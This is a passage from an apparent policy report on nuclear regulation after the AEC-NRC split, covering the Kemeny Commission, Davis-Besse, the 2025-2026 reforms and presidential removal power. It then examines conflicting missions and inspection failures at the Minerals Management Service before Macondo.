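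Congress also added money to the administration's 1976 budget request for the NRC so that the agency could hire more inspection and enforcement staff (White House papers, 1975). After a split, legislators may use their power over the budget to strengthen safety work as well as to hurry it.

The clearest early sign of the NRC's independence was its treatment of a risk study that the AEC had commissioned in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that estimated the chance of a severe reactor accident by tracing how combinations of equipment failures could lead to one. The final report, published in October 1975, concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures and plane crashes. Critics inside and outside the NRC argued that the report had missed some paths to a major accident and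 that its data did not support the comparisons in its summary. In January 1979, two months before the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary, giving up a reassuring claim that would have helped the industry.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel did not clearly show the operators what was happening. The emergency core cooling system, which the AEC had spent years defending, started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

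Regulators and companies had concentrated on the risk that a large pipe would suddenly break. At Three Mile Island, a fairly small mechanical failure became a disaster for the reactor because of how people responded to it. The dispute over the cooling tests had concerned a real uncertainty, but fully resolving it would not have prevented this accident.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* said that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still affected how the NRC regulated. The commission accepted that some compromise between safety and an industry's needs was inevitable, but thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

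Their evidence began with licensing, where applicants had to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not those in which two failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island. Reviewers strictly examined equipment labelled "safety-related" but exempted other equipment from most requirements, even if its failure could affect safety. They paid too little attention to operator training. NRC staff could label a problem that affected many plants "generic", and applicants then did not have to solve it before getting a licence. The Kemeny Commission found that this label could become a convenient way to put off a hard decision.

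The NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power, also let plants start running with some safety questions unresolved. Three Mile Island Unit 2 still had such questions open when its core partly melted, thirteen months after it received its operating licence. Two decades earlier, even defenders of the Fermi construction permit had expected safety questions to be answered before the decision on an operating licence.

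Inspection was no better. Inspectors often failed to make independent checks, and many did not understand their enormous manual. Some struggled to get their superiors to focus on serious safety problems. The NRC relied heavily on companies' own records and made little use of its fairly limited power to fine them. It collected a lot of information about operating plants but had no systematic way to look for warning patterns.

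Not all of this is evidence of a promotional attitude. Engineers may neglect operator training because they are used to thinking about equipment, and inspectors may perform badly because their instructions are poor. The Kemeny Commission explicitly connected the AEC's old attitude with two narrower findings. NRC staff were reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences, and some key officers below the commissioners still held the promotional philosophy. The reluctance fits a promotional attitude well, since it saved plant owners money. But an agency with a large backlog might also avoid reopening finished cases.

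Some of the trouble may have come from how Congress designed the NRC. The Senate committee had abolished the AEC's post of director of regulation so that the heads of three offices, for reactors, nuclear materials and research, could deal directly with the commissioners. The final Act allowed for an executive director but barred that official from limiting the office heads' direct access to the commissioners. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC's main offices communicated too little and that its five commissioners were unsure of their role. It also thought the NRC had been too strict in applying its rules against commissioners discussing licensing cases with key staff. Such rules help keep individual decisions fair, but they can also prevent an agency's leaders from learning what its experts know.

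The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, who could reorganise the staff and bring in new people. Its members evidently thought a clear mission was not enough without someone able to enforce it. Carter kept the five-member body but strengthened its chairman's powers in 1980. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the NRC then survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

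### Enforcement after Three Mile Island

The NRC changed its behaviour much more visibly after the Three Mile Island accident than after the split. It tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators, and promoted the use of control-room simulators. It placed more resident inspectors, who work permanently at a plant, until every site had at least two. It also set up an office to study operating data from all plants. Malfunctions like those in the accident had happened elsewhere, including at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had worked out the lesson and passed it on to other operators.

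The NRC imposed about eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The number of operating plants had also grown, but by much less, and Congress had raised the maximum fine in 1980. The increase is good evidence that the NRC had become more willing to punish violations. It is weaker evidence that plants had become safer, because fines may also rise when inspectors inspect more closely or companies behave worse. Fines are also easy to count, so an agency under pressure to look tough may favour them over less visible safety work.

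Even after the NRC's enforcement became stricter, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised it in 1997 for tolerating declining performance at plants instead of making their owners fix long-standing problems promptly. The NRC had no reactors of its own to promote and had resident inspectors at the plants, but its officials still had to decide when a series of individually tolerable faults justified a costly confrontation with a company. According to the auditors, they often waited too long.

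A year later the pressure came from the opposite direction. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, thought the agency regulated too heavily and threatened to cut its funding sharply. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) refers to the agency's "near-death experience" of the 1990s. In 2000 the NRC adopted a new Reactor Oversight Process. EIRP (2026), the organisation that published the report, describes it as the NRC's first comprehensive approach based on plants' performance and on estimates of risk. Concentrating on the largest risks can make inspection better as well as cheaper, so the change does not prove that the NRC gave in. But a senator could still threaten to punish the NRC for slowing the industry down, even though the agency had no duty to promote it.

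The most troubling case came at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the earlier warning. In 2001, inspectors at similar reactors found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. NRC staff drafted an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. Its owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water at that spot.

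That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. Unlike Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted for the Fermi permit in 1956, the staff had no reactor programme to protect, yet they still gave great weight to the owner's costs. A regulator may reasonably consider costs when it knows the risk is small, but the Davis-Besse inspection was meant to find out whether it was.

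### How much credit the split deserves

Regulation was becoming stricter and better funded before Congress broke up the AEC. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, AEC spending on regulating nuclear power rose from $9 million in fiscal year 1969 to $54 million in 1974. Over the same period, the number of plants that were running, under construction, under review or planned rose from 104 to 247. Spending per plant therefore rose by a factor of about two and a half, without adjusting for inflation. The regulatory staff grew from 540 in 1971 to about 1,400 in 1974.

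The AEC had already asked for 1,745 regulatory staff for fiscal year 1975, and the budget office expected the reorganisation to raise the number to 1,923. Under those plans, about two-thirds of the increase over 1974 would have happened without a split. The committee still called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". That was fair because development received six times as much money, though the gap had been much wider in 1969.

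Pressure from courts and the public explains much of this earlier change. After the federal appeals court ruled against the AEC in July 1971, the agency had to take environmental reviews seriously. Opponents also contested more and more licences. Such pressure affected companies directly too, as in the dispute over waste heat. Utilities at first resisted paying for cooling towers and ponds but, according to Walker and Wellock, then found lawsuits, delays and public hostility more costly than the equipment. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling systems. Congress also gave the AEC authority over the problem, in a law that applied to most fossil fuel plants too, but Walker and Wellock give more weight to the utilities' own decision to change.

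The same public pressure helped bring about the split, so simply comparing the AEC before 1975 with the NRC afterwards is misleading. Distrust of nuclear power would probably have made regulation stricter in the later period even without the split. Supporters of separation can fairly answer that public pressure achieves more when the agency has no reactors of its own to defend. The AEC did respond to its critics, but it also hid test results that might have endangered its breeder programme.

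The accident best explains the changes after 1979. The NRC had been independent for more than four years when it happened, and the Kemeny Commission still found timid enforcement, neglect of operators and no systematic study of past incidents. The NRC then acted on each of those failings. If separation had been enough to produce strict enforcement, more of that work should have been under way before the accident.

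Four years may be too short a period to judge the split, because the NRC had inherited the AEC's staff, rules and half-finished cases. The split may also have affected how the government responded to the accident. An AEC still trying to build a breeder reactor might have spent 1979 defending nuclear power as well as correcting its rules. But the AEC's secrecy about the 1970 cooling tests is weak evidence of how it would have responded, because officials could keep a small experiment in Idaho quiet for months but could not have hidden an accident that led about 144,000 people to leave their homes.

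The case for the split is strongest where the Act moved a specific power. After January 1975, nobody responsible for developing reactors could overrule the regulators on a licence or take money from their safety research to pay for a breeder reactor. A court ruling or an accident might not have brought about those two changes. They allowed the NRC to be strict, but how strict it was depended much more on what its staff had learned to worry about and what Congress would tolerate.

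## Did separation make nuclear regulation too cautious?

The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC had been too easy on the nuclear industry. Utilities, and later members of Congress from both parties, have complained that it is too strict. They argue that the 1974 split left regulators with nothing to gain from a new reactor. Congress will demand an explanation if regulators license a plant that melts down, but if they take so long over a sound design that the utility builds a gas plant instead, there is no accident to investigate and no obvious victim. This puts them in a position much like that of an imagined permit office judged only on the faults it misses, which would score best by approving nothing.

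Excessive caution may harm the public as well as the industry. Longstreth and colleagues cite data on accidents and air pollution by which nuclear power is about as safe as renewable energy and far safer than coal. If a utility abandons a reactor and keeps an old coal plant running, the smoke can make people nearby ill, but the NRC's safety record doesn't include those illnesses. An expensive rule that makes reactors slightly safer can therefore leave the public worse off. President Donald Trump made a similar argument in Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, accusing the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of "ignoring the reality that substitute forms of energy production also carry risk".

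Critics often point to the rules on radiation. The NRC assumes that even the smallest dose adds to a person's risk of cancer. It limits doses and also requires plant operators to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. In 2021 the agency refused to abandon the assumption, while admitting that it is "generally impossible" to tell whether very low doses cause any disease. Critics say that operators spend more on the last small reductions than the harm could justify. They may be right, but the split did not create the standard, which dates from 1972, when the AEC was still promoting reactors.

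### Slow plants and frustrated operators

Trump's order also faulted the NRC for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The number of licences is a poor measure of caution, because the NRC can only license plants that somebody wants to build. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978. The NRC issued operating licences during the 1980s as utilities finished plants they had already started, and after that it had few left to license.

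The two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania are a better comparison because they share a site. Unit 1 received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence in July 1976, six years later. Unit 2 received its permit in May 1974 and its licence in August 1987, thirteen years later. Changing safety requirements probably explain part of the difference, since Unit 2 was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident. But growth in electricity demand also slowed in those years, which may have given the utility less reason to finish Unit 2 quickly.

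Applicants pay for the time the NRC spends on their reviews. Since 1990 Congress has required the agency to recover most of its budget through fees, at first at least 90 per cent. A slow review therefore increases an applicant's fees as well as delaying its project. This is a burden for a small company with a new design, but Congress imposed the fees to reduce the federal deficit, and could have charged the AEC's applicants in the same way.

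Plant operators have complained about inspections too. In a 1981 survey they said the NRC's frequent new orders and reporting requirements distracted them from running their plants safely. In 1994 several utilities hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the agency. Its consultants found that the official rules kept plants safe but inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Forty-one per cent of the plant employees they surveyed reported retribution by the NRC for not going along with its requests.

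The utilities paid for that study, but the NRC's own inspector general confirmed part of it. A 1995 audit found that inspectors and their supervisors had no clear idea how to focus on more serious safety issues. Two years later the inspector general criticised the agency's response to a controversy at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where refuelling procedures had violated the plant's licence. The NRC had begun strictly enforcing every requirement, including many that mattered little for safety.

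Congress's auditors were criticising the NRC for leniency that same year, and both criticisms may have been correct. Inspectors who cannot tell serious faults from trivial ones will be too hard on some plants and too soft on others. That is a problem of training and judgment, and giving the agency a duty to promote nuclear power would not have solved it.

Strict inspection does not seem to have stopped existing plants from improving. In the 1980s American reactors ran just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in Germany. By 2000 the American figure had begun to exceed 90 per cent. Most of that improvement came before the NRC adopted its more flexible Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, although Longstreth and colleagues credit the utilities for it.

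### What the dates show

The slowdown in licensing began before the split in January 1975, so the split can't have started it. The average time to obtain a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Historians at the NRC give a smaller rise, but on either figure reviews became much slower while the AEC was still responsible for promoting reactors.

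The AEC had too few reviewers for the surge in applications, and it also faced more opposition. Outsiders mounted major challenges in nine licensing hearings in 1970, up from one in 1966. The 1971 court ruling that made the agency take environmental reviews seriously then added about two years to pending cases. The AEC's own rules on emergency cooling led to the closure of one plant and slow redesigns at others.

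Reactor orders stopped in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, so the NRC's tougher rules after the accident cannot have been the original cause. But the NRC had already been open for three years by then, so the timing does not rule out an effect from its earlier regulation. Supporters of the over-caution argument can also say that the split kept licensing slow even if it did not make it slow in the first place, because an AEC that still wanted reactors might have worked harder to clear the delays of the 1980s.

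The 2000s provide some evidence on that point. When utilities became interested in reactors again, Congress raised the NRC's budget from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff grew from 3,100 to more than 4,000. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. A regulator determined to avoid new plants probably wouldn't have hired so many people to review them. Then the recession reduced demand for electricity, cheap shale gas undercut nuclear power, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan renewed public fears. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that the revival collapsed before anyone could fully test the NRC's approach to licensing.

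### How much regulation added to the cost

Reactors became much more expensive from the 1970s onwards. Longstreth and colleagues blame several things, including slower growth in demand, higher labour costs, trouble with financing, contested hearings and delays in settling technical questions. They do not estimate how much each contributed.

Such an estimate is hard to make because the causes multiply each other. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built plant when a new safety rule stops work for a year. The delay costs $50 million in interest at a rate of 5 per cent, and $120 million at 12 per cent. An analyst could blame the extra $70 million on the regulator, who caused the delay, or on the lenders, who charged the higher rate. If the plant was still unfinished because of poor management, the managers share the blame too. A convincing study would need to compare similar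 plants that met the same rule at different stages of construction, or similar plants with similar financing under different rules.

Even a delay clearly caused by regulation may have nothing to do with excessive caution. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, were the first to use a combined construction and operating licence. The NRC had created this licence partly to protect builders from having to change a finished plant after it had approved the construction. But the design was new, and during construction the builders found they needed to make 180 small changes, each of which required a licence amendment.

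The NRC has recently sped up its reviews without taking on the job of promoting reactors. It finished its technical review of the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Early data show that review schedules for applications to increase the power of existing plants fell by 40 per cent. These results suggest that a regulator with a single mission need not be slow, though they do not show whether the faster reviews were as thorough.

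### Congress rewrites the mission

Congress first tried to fix the rules for new kinds of reactor. The NRC's licensing rules assumed that reactors were cooled by ordinary water, but many new designs use other coolants. In 2016 Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a Senate subcommittee that applying those rules to advanced reactors was like assessing electric cars with specifications for catalytic converters. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in early 2019, ordered the NRC to create a licensing process for reactors of any type.

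Some supporters of nuclear power doubted that this would help. A 2018 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that writing the new rules would take several years and probably would not speed up licensing. The rules did take several years, and the NRC released the final version, known as Part 53, on March 30, 2026, after more than 30 public meetings. Early reviewers have found significant improvements in it for some advanced reactors.

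The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with overwhelming bipartisan support, went further. Congress cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants to less than half the usual rate and told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the safe use of nuclear energy. The old mission statement mainly described licensing and regulating to protect the public. Under the new one, adopted on January 24, 2025, the NRC protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies".

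Enabling reactors is a weaker goal than promoting them. The AEC offered subsidies and free fuel to get reactors built, and the NRC offers neither. But the new wording lets Congress judge the agency partly by reactor deployment, which is easier to measure than safety. The statement also presents deployment as a way of protecting the public, so staff can't use it to choose between the two when they conflict. A reviewer who wants another six months to study a design could reasonably be unsure which goal comes first.

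### The president's power over the commissioners

Executive Order 14300 put much more pressure on the NRC than Congress had. Trump gave the agency 18 months for a "review and wholesale revision" of its regulations. He told it to set deadlines for licensing decisions, enforce them with caps on fees, and cut staff outside reactor licensing. Under a separate order, White House officials now review the NRC's draft rules, and the agency can no longer release early drafts for public comment.

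On June 13, 2025, three weeks after signing Executive Order 14300, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term ran through 2029. No NRC commissioner had been fired before. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Hanson said he was fired without cause and contrary to existing law. The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents people who work in the field, warned that arbitrary removals would create uncertainty and could delay the expansion of nuclear power.

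The 1974 Act set the same limits on removing NRC commissioners as applied to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the FTC's limits violate the Constitution. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the removal of the heads of independent commissions.

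The justices decided only the FTC's case, and on the same day they upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. But similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority reasoned that when officials issue binding rules for private parties or decide cases against them, they exercise executive power and so must answer to the president. NRC commissioners do both. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, listed the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, 2026).

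Supporters of the ruling can point out that independent commissioners were never free of politics. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that freedom from the president often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress. The NRC's experience with Senator Domenici, who threatened to cut its budget by a third, partly supports this.

Still, the ruling probably changes who decides when promoters want a reactor and safety officials object. If *Slaughter* applies to the NRC, the president can dismiss the officials who license reactors as freely as those at the Department of Energy who develop them. The two organisations remain separate, but both answer to a president who wants reactors built quickly. Congress could restore some protection by requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority vote, before the NRC can act. The Congressional Research Service notes that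 such rules might also slow an agency or stop it from acting.

### The new rules of 2026

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed more than 550 pages of changes to reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said they would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades*, 2026). The agency expects the changes to save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion. Companies could start building parts of a plant that do not affect safety as soon as the NRC accepts their application for review (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Renewals of operating licences would last 40 years instead of 20. A companion proposal would drop the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") wording but keep the existing dose limits.

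The NRC would also let companies build reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified it. This bears on promotion because a plant's benefits would count in a decision about its safety. Commissioner Vance did something similar when he voted for the Fermi permit. An open comparison of risks and benefits is better than an unstated preference, and it answers the complaint that regulators ignore what the public loses when nobody builds a plant. But the result will depend on who estimates the benefits, and the applicant will have the most reason to estimate them high.

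The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal in general but worried about its breadth and speed. In a letter to Nieh, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), it warned that the proposal could introduce contradictions and that removing detailed requirements might create new safety weaknesses.

One of their concerns was how the NRC would decide which accidents a designer must study. Under the draft guidance, designers would use cautious assumptions for accidents whose initial cause is expected at least once in 10,000 years at a given reactor. They could use more realistic assumptions for rarer accidents, and could usually ignore those whose cause is rarer than once in a million years. The committee thought this approach workable, but questioned whether following rules written for large water-cooled reactors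 would guarantee enough layers of protection in a new design. It also found the guidance on plant sites unclear about sudden surges in the chain reaction, which in some very small reactors could do more damage than a loss of cooling. The committee had raised a similar concern about the Fermi reactor seventy years earlier.

Other rules changed two of the safeguards that Congress created in 1957, mandatory public hearings and ACRS review. In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) gave the agency more freedom in how it conducts the mandatory hearings. In October it finished a separate rule for cases that opponents contest. Such hearings often took years, and the NRC now aims to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets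 Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will begin before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review, which saves time but may leave opponents to make their case without the staff's full analysis. Another October rule lets applicants reuse safety work from reactors that the Department of Energy has already authorised.

On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a rule that would focus the ACRS on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change. Many outside experts would probably agree. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit, interviewed regulators and committee members and concluded that ACRS reviews were valuable for new designs but generally not useful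 for familiar ones.

The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections, and comments are due by December 17, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter. Gayed adds that the rule would end mandatory ACRS review of licence renewals. If the NRC also adopts its July proposal, a plant could gain another 40 years of operation without the committee's review. That may be too relaxed, because Davis-Besse was a familiar type of reactor, and the acid that nearly ate through its lid had been leaking unnoticed.

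### Correction or a return to promotion?

Supporters think these changes correct a mission that covered only one kind of harm. Congress debated the 2019 and 2024 Acts at length, members of both parties voted for them, and neither Act requires the NRC to approve an unsafe reactor. Some of the old rules didn't suit new technology. Supporters argue that the NRC can acknowledge the benefits of nuclear power and still reject a bad design.

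Critics see the AEC's promotional role coming back. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025) quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman, who called Hanson's dismissal part of an effort to undermine the agency's independence and integrity. Longstreth and colleagues support many of the reforms but warn against arbitrary deadlines and think the NRC must stay visibly independent. They point out that many reactor developers are now start-ups, and a company facing bankruptcy has good reason to take risks with a demonstration plant.

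At an annual conference in 1989, the NRC's senior manager described its relations with the industry by saying, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." At the same conference in 2026, Rita Baranwal, an executive at the reactor company Radiant, said that working with the NRC now "feels like a partnership". Both sides could cite this change, because better communication might explain it, and so might less demanding regulators.

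Congress's changes fit the first view fairly well. The president's new control over commissioners fits the second better, because it affects whether they can refuse a licence, whatever the rules require. This power would do less harm if an administration never used it to influence a licensing decision, but commissioners who know what happened to Hanson might do what the president wants without being threatened.

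A record free of core damage to 2036 would be very weak evidence that the reforms had not made plants more dangerous. Suppose the country has 100 reactors, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage in any year. The chance of a decade without core damage would be about 90 per cent. If weaker regulation doubled the risk at every reactor, the chance would still be about 82 per cent.

Records of the NRC's decisions would be more useful. Researchers could count how often its staff or the ACRS asked for more time or evidence, and how often the commissioners overruled them to meet a deadline. They could also have a second team, with no deadline, check a sample of fast-tracked applications for serious faults the first team missed. If it found none, the old reviews were probably longer than necessary. At operating plants, researchers could track equipment failures and near misses, which happen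 far more often than accidents, while checking that inspectors still looked for them as carefully as before.

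## Did conflicting missions cause the failures at the Minerals Management Service?

Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 because an earlier division of the work had failed. Two Interior Department agencies had shared it. The Bureau of Land Management prepared offshore tracts and sold the leases, and the United States Geological Survey (USGS), a scientific agency, supervised the wells and collected royalties, the share of production that companies owe the government. Auditors had complained since the late 1950s that the USGS collected royalties badly. In 1982 an independent panel, the Linowes Commission, found that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies were taking oil without reporting it. The USGS also had two goals, and its scientists had neglected the accounting. The panel recommended a new agency staffed by financial professionals.

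Watt gave MMS the royalty work in January 1982 and the offshore leasing and safety work later that year. Carrigan shows that the merger was popular. Congress's auditors had already suggested combining the minerals work, and the House Appropriations Committee approved because the old division of work had often caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Few people seem to have worried about putting leasing and safety in one agency. People were more inclined to ask why Watt had left out onshore leasing and inspection.

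MMS combined leasing, safety and revenue collection. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), it collected revenue from wells on land as well as at sea, and it shared the regulation of drilling with the Coast Guard. The House Oversight Committee (2009) put the Interior Department's oil and gas fees and royalties for fiscal year 2008 at $22.3 billion. The law on offshore drilling called for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". It required MMS to pursue both goals but did not specify how much delay was acceptable for the sake of a safeguard.

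### Gifts and misconduct

The agency's best-known scandal concerned its royalty-in-kind office, which took some royalties as oil and gas and sold them on the open market. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Gregory W. Smith* (2008) records that the inquiry began in late 2006 with a confidential source's allegations against the office's director. Carrigan recounts that by September 2008, investigators had found that nine employees had accepted meals, trips and other gifts from the industry. Two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. These employees sold oil and did not inspect rigs or approve wells, so the scandal is weak evidence of how MMS regulated safety.

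A second investigation did involve inspectors. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et al* (2010) describes a culture of accepting gifts at the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Offshore companies bought inspectors lunch and paid for them to enter shooting contests. Two inspectors flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane, as guests of a manager at an offshore production company. Another inspector admitted using crystal methamphetamine and said he might have been under its influence at work.

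It is harder to show that the gifts changed any inspection. The inspectors denied it, and federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. Investigators checked 556 inspection files for forged entries and could not establish any fraud. They also found that one inspector had visited four Island Operating Company platforms while negotiating a job with the company, and had reported no violations. But he had reported only 16 violations in his previous 47 inspections of the company's platforms. If each came from a different inspection, then at that rate he had about a one-in-five chance of reporting none on four visits in a row.

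An e-mail from one of the football guests is more worrying. He told an oil company employee that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". The district manager, Larry Williamson, told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry", and said that many inspectors had grown up with the people they inspected. This kind of regulatory capture doesn't require bribes, and it has little to do with the agency's other missions, because a bureau responsible only for safety would have hired inspectors from the same towns.

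Most of the gift-taking had stopped three years before the oil spill. In January 2007 MMS fired Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, who had accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from a drilling contractor. He had then improperly issued a letter that appeared to help the contractor claim $90 million in insurance. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Inspectors said the gift-taking ended quickly after he was fired, which suggests that ordinary discipline could fix this part of the problem without a reorganisation.

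### Lease sales and environmental review

The clearest evidence of a conflict between missions comes from the agency's own scientists. In 2006 Jeff Childs, a biologist in the Alaska office, concluded that a large oil spill could harm fish populations for three or more generations. Under federal law, that finding would have required MMS to complete a longer environmental study before selling leases in the Beaufort Sea. The regional supervisor for leasing and environment left Childs a note warning that the resulting delay would "not go over well with HQ and others". Childs did not change his conclusion, so a manager rewrote the section. The sale went ahead in 2007 and drew $42 million in bids, according to Jaffe and Olinger, in *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight*.

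The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) helps explain such decisions. MMS judged some managers partly by whether they met leasing deadlines or approved development, while its scientists were responsible for finding environmental harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts trouble from this arrangement because missed deadlines are easier to see than avoided spills. In another case, managers conditionally approved a company's plan to set anchors in a sensitive area before anyone had done the required seabed survey, because they thought the survey would delay the company unnecessarily. The inspector general concluded that lease sales had taken priority over full consideration of environmental effects.

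Some managers disagreed. One supervisor thought archaeologists requested information as a "hold-up technique" to delay drilling. The investigators also did their fieldwork in nine weeks just after the spill, when employees had good reason to distance themselves from past decisions. But the note to Childs was written well before the spill, and it gives the delay to the lease sale as the reason for resisting his finding.

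MMS also let most projects proceed without a detailed individual review. Jaffe and Olinger found that, from 2004, 67 per cent of more than 6,200 exploration and development plans received "categorical exclusions", exempting them from further environmental analysis. The agency said that hundreds of earlier assessments had shown no need for more. That argument is reasonable for routine wells in familiar water, but it depends on the earlier assessments having correctly judged the worst that could happen. In 2006 MMS had estimated the largest likely spill in the central Gulf at 4,600 barrels, less than the Macondo well later released in a day. It based that estimate on records of spills from 1985 to 1999, before companies began drilling in deeper water with larger rigs.

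### Weak checks on drilling

MMS accepted a 583-page spill plan from BP that listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf of Mexico, where there are none. More seriously, the plan did not discuss how to stop a deep-water blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas. Jaffe and Olinger also report that a consultant warned MMS in about 2004 about blowout preventers, the assemblies of valves and rams that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. The consultant doubted that the rams on some new rigs could cut through drill pipe at the greatest depths where those rigs might work. MMS passed the warning on to companies but did not require better equipment.

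The agency's engineers could also let companies depart from the rules, and did so at least once in 675 of the 3,370 drilling permits they approved in the Gulf between 2005 and 2010. Several companies received permission to test the cutting rams every 14 days instead of every seven. The inspector general found that some requests lacked the required justification, and could not tell whether the companies needed the longer interval or only wanted to save time.

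The engineers were also short of time. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, largely because of hurricane damage and efforts to prevent more. By 2010 one engineer had a backlog of about 400. At night, engineers on call had to judge some requests without access to the agency's database, and some companies called one district after another until someone approved their request.

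Inspectors were also scarce, with 55 in the Gulf region for about 3,100 production facilities and 100 drilling rigs. They had no formal training programme, and only 39 per cent of those surveyed thought they had received enough training. Some relied on company employees to explain new equipment to them. Oil companies paid better, and MMS offered inspectors little chance of promotion. In its staffing plan, the agency classed contracting and computer specialists as "mission-critical", but not inspectors.

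Inspectors who found a violation could do little about it short of shutting down equipment. The law capped fines at $35,000 a day for each violation, while many companies spent $500,000 to $1 million a day running a facility. In 2009 inspectors recorded 2,298 violations, and MMS collected fines in 20 cases, totaling $919,000.

The Pacific region had the same three missions as the Gulf, but 92 per cent of its inspections were unannounced, compared with less than 3 per cent in the Gulf. It had five inspectors for 23 facilities. This suggests that an agency with conflicting missions could still inspect thoroughly if it had enough staff. However, President George H. W. Bush had closed almost the whole California coast to new development in 1990, so the Pacific office also had few leases to promote. The comparison cannot show whether its inspectors did better because they had more time or because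 they faced less pressure.

### What went wrong at Macondo

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up from BP's Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate, blamed "a series of missteps and oversights and an overall failure of management". It attributed the disaster to identifiable mistakes by BP, rig owner Transocean, and cement supplier Halliburton, according to Process Engineering's *US final report* (2011).

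Cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to keep oil and gas out. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that some foamed cement may have been left there by mistake, and that it probably would not have been strong enough to resist the pressure. The crew then ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. The crew, not government officials, misread the result and treated the well as sealed.

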